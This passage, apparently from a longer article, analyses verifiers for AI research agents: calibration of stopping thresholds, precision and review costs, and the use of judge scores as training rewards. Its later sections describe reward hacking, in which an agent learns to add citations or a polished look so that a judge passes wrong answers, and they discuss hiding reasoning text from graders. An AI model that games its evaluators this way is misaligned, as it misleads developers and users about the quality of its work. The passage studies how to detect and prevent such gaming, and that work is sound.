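The method sets its threshold using a separate group of past runs. It records the highest value of $M_t$ that each successful run reached and chooses a threshold that few of these values exceeded, with a margin for the small sample. In use, it stops a run as soon as $M_t$ passes this threshold. Because the calibration uses each run's highest value, the limit on false alarms applies to the whole run.

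The limit itself holds only with a chosen probability, since an unlucky calibration sample could produce a bad threshold. If the false alarm rate should stay below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of successful calibration runs must be at least

$$n \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For an overall false alarm rate of 10%, split as in the experiments ($\alpha = 0.09$, $\delta = 0.01$), the method needs at least 49 successful runs to be able to reject anything. A few hundred calibration runs were enough for good results in the experiments.

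On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the researchers set a 40% limit on the share of successful runs that could be rejected. E-valuator caught 78% of unsuccessful runs and rejected 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of unsuccessful runs but exceeded the limit, rejecting 60% of successful ones.

On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early with E-valuator saved only 16% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The six test sets cover mathematics and question answering, not research on the open web. Zeng and colleagues list verification at each step of a search as future work.

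### When the guarantee stops holding

The guarantee assumes that successful runs in deployment resemble those in the calibration data. Misleading sources can break this assumption. Suppose the calibration runs contained no misleading pages, but a deployed agent finds a false page, compares it with better sources and rejects it. The conflict and several changes of direction in its trace may lower the verifier's scores even though the answer is right.

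If 10% of the right answers come from such runs, and the test rejects 40% of those and 10% of the rest, the overall false alarm rate is 13% instead of the intended 10%. The increase would be larger during an attack that affected most searches.

The guarantee also doesn't limit misses. A misled agent with a neat trace can score as well as one with a right answer, and the test will let it finish. Developers can reverse the two hypotheses to limit misses instead, but they would then have to calibrate on unsuccessful runs. A limit calibrated on ordinary failures would not cover runs misled by a new kind of source, so the calibration data would need to include such runs.

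### How many rejections are correct

DeepVerifier's precision of 75% comes from a test in which nearly half of the answers were wrong. Most services presumably have a lower error rate. If a service gave 10,000 answers and 1,000 of them were wrong, DeepVerifier would, at the measured rates, reject 714 of the wrong answers and 1,875 of the 9,000 right ones. Only 28% of its rejections would be correct.

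The verifier would still be useful, since about 3.9% of accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 10% without it. But the service would have to withhold or recheck a quarter of its output. If the agent's error rate were 5%, only 15% of rejections would be correct, and if it were 2%, fewer than 7% would be. These figures assume that the verifier's rates stay the same. That is probably optimistic, because a better agent's errors may be harder to spot.

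The reduced versions of DeepVerifier, which had lower recall but fewer false alarms, look better when a person has to read every rejected trace. The table uses the same 10,000 answers and half an hour per trace:

| Version | Answers rejected | Correct rejections | Reviewers' hours | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2,589 | 28% | 1,295 | 286 |
| No narrow questions | 1,039 | 46% | 519 | 524 |
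| No searches | 143 | 100% | 71 | 857 |

With the full system, reviewers spend about 1.8 hours for each wrong answer they find, compared with 1.1 hours without the narrow questions and 5 hours if they read random traces. Adding the narrow questions catches another 238 wrong answers and takes another 776 hours of reading. The perfect precision in the last row may be luck, because it is based on 48 right answers, none of them wrongly rejected. A true false-alarm rate as high as 7% would be compatible with that result, and would add more than 600 false alarms to the 143 correct rejections.

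At the wage of $20 an hour assumed earlier, half an hour of review costs $10. If the reviewer always reaches the right verdict, reviewing an answer the full system rejected is worthwhile when a wrong answer would do more than about $36 of harm. For an accepted answer, the threshold is about $260. A service that answers casual questions might therefore just attach a warning to rejected answers, while one that handles medical or legal questions might have people check even some of the accepted ones.

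Shorter reviews, perhaps with the help of receipts like Sauron's, would change these figures more than a small improvement in precision.

The verifier's searches cost money too. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, checking an answer took 16% to 94% as many search calls as proposing it, depending on the model and benchmark. A service could reduce this cost by having the verifier read the trace first and run new searches only for answers that matter or look doubtful. However, the verifier could then miss an error when the trace contains only a convincing false page, because the answer would not look doubtful.

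### Turning scores into training

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. Training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. If a task has a known answer, a program or a model can determine the reward by comparing the agent's answer with it. A long report has no such answer, so developers use a judge's score as the reward.

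StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training an agent with 32 billion parameters on tasks that are scored by a separate judge model. Each task has a rubric, a checklist of weighted requirements in which those that describe faults have negative weights. When the agent finishes its report, a smaller judge, trained to imitate a stronger model's scores, marks each item. Using the stronger model itself would have required dozens of calls per report.

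The judge originally marked each criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied. Other models and human experts often disagreed about "partially", so the developers removed it from the reward. A partly met requirement now earns nothing, and a partly present fault incurs the full penalty. If the plant question required a report to state when production began, an answer of "2014 or 2016" would earn nothing for that requirement.

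The finished agent scored 61.4 on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for research reports, just below Gemini's research agent at 63.7. That score reflects three stages of training, so it doesn't measure how much the judge's reward contributed.

Verifiers can also improve training data before any rewards are involved. For Marco DeepResearch, Zhu and colleagues generated questions and had one model look for a second answer that met all the conditions. If it found one, another model added a condition to exclude it, for up to ten rounds. They also created example runs in which a verifier checked intermediate results and the agent revised those that failed. A third step, reinforcement learning, rewarded answers that matched a reference answer. The table shows accuracy before and after each step, in percent:

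| Step | BrowseComp, 200 questions | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that questions have one answer | 14.2 → 13.8 | 24.5 → 26.8 | 55.3 → 57.6 | 67.0 → 68.3 |
| Adding runs with verification | 13.8 → 14.5 | 26.8 → 27.0 | 57.6 → 62.8 | 68.3 → 70.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.5 → 17.3 | 27.1 → 29.3 | 59.2 → 61.2 | 68.3 → 75.0 |

Most of these gains are small. A difference of 0.8 points on 200 questions amounts to fewer than two questions, which could easily be chance. The second row also compares different amounts of training data, so the extra runs may have helped even without the verification in them. The same agent gained more from verifying its answers during use than from any of these training steps.

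Wan and colleagues used correct verdicts as training data. They ran DeepVerifier on 400 answers, kept the checks that reached the right verdict, and turned them into 4,646 examples. An 8-billion-parameter model trained partly on these examples improved by 5.5 points on GAIA over ten feedback rounds, reaching 32.2%. A similar model trained without them improved by 2.6 points. Filtering the checks this way requires knowing the correct answers.

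Kwok and colleagues added a verifier's score to the usual reward for correct answers in mathematics. The model reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps. Keeping the reward for correctness limits the damage a bad verifier can do, but open-ended research has no equally dependable reward.

### Learning to look well sourced

Training an agent on the judge's verdicts rewards any answer the judge accepts, including wrong ones. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers, 10% of wrong answers with few citations, and 30% of wrong answers with many. If an agent is right half the time and its wrong answers have few citations, the judge passes 50% of its answers. If the agent learns to add many citations to its wrong answers, the judge passes 60%, although the agent is still right only half the time.

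When developers train the agent on the verifier's verdicts, the agent can learn to exploit the verifier's misses, which don't change its behavior in ordinary use. The miss rate may therefore be higher after training, and the developers need to measure it again.

The StepFun report gives evidence of this gap in a research agent. Earlier versions scored 57 on ResearchRubrics, which the developers considered high, but human evaluators found that the agent's reports tended to list fragments of information instead of analysing them. The developers blamed the checklist format, which rewards a report for containing each expected point but not for connecting the points. When they asked the agent for fewer lists and more depth, it often stopped writing too soon and left points out.

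They responded by adding a step to the production of training reports that rewrote the findings as connected paragraphs. A judge kept a rewritten report only if it had more depth and better logic without losing coverage. The case shows that a report can score high on a checklist even when the research behind it is weak. It doesn't show that the reward caused the habit, or that the agent learned to make unsupported claims look well sourced.

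*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to test what causes reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing better work. It puts known biases into a judge and observes how they lead to this behaviour. For research agents, a tester could use a judge that favours long source lists and see whether the agent starts citing pages it never opened.

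### Keeping another verifier out of training

A second verifier that is not used in training can show whether the agent has improved or only learned to exploit the first. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which is used only for evaluation. The panel's verdict on each requirement is the one all three models agree on. If the training judge's scores rise while the panel's do not, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

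The panel is an imperfect standard. Its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human graders in medicine and science, which is about the level of agreement among human graders themselves. The panel also uses the same checklists as the training judge. If a checklist rewards the number of citations rather than their quality, the panel's and the judge's scores will both rise, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

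For research agents, the independent verifier should also have different instructions and, if possible, its own search index, because a false page that convinces both verifiers would raise both scores. Developers shouldn't use the independent verifier to choose between versions of the agent either, because repeated selection would gradually fit the agent to that verifier too. Questions with known answers and planted misleading pages, kept out of training, would provide a check that doesn't depend on any judge's opinion of the report.

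The agent's reasoning text needs similar protection. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it hides this text from graders. If graders could see it, training might reward reasoning that sounds careful, whether or not the agent had been careful. The reasoning would then be a less reliable record for a verifier that later used it to find where a run went wrong.
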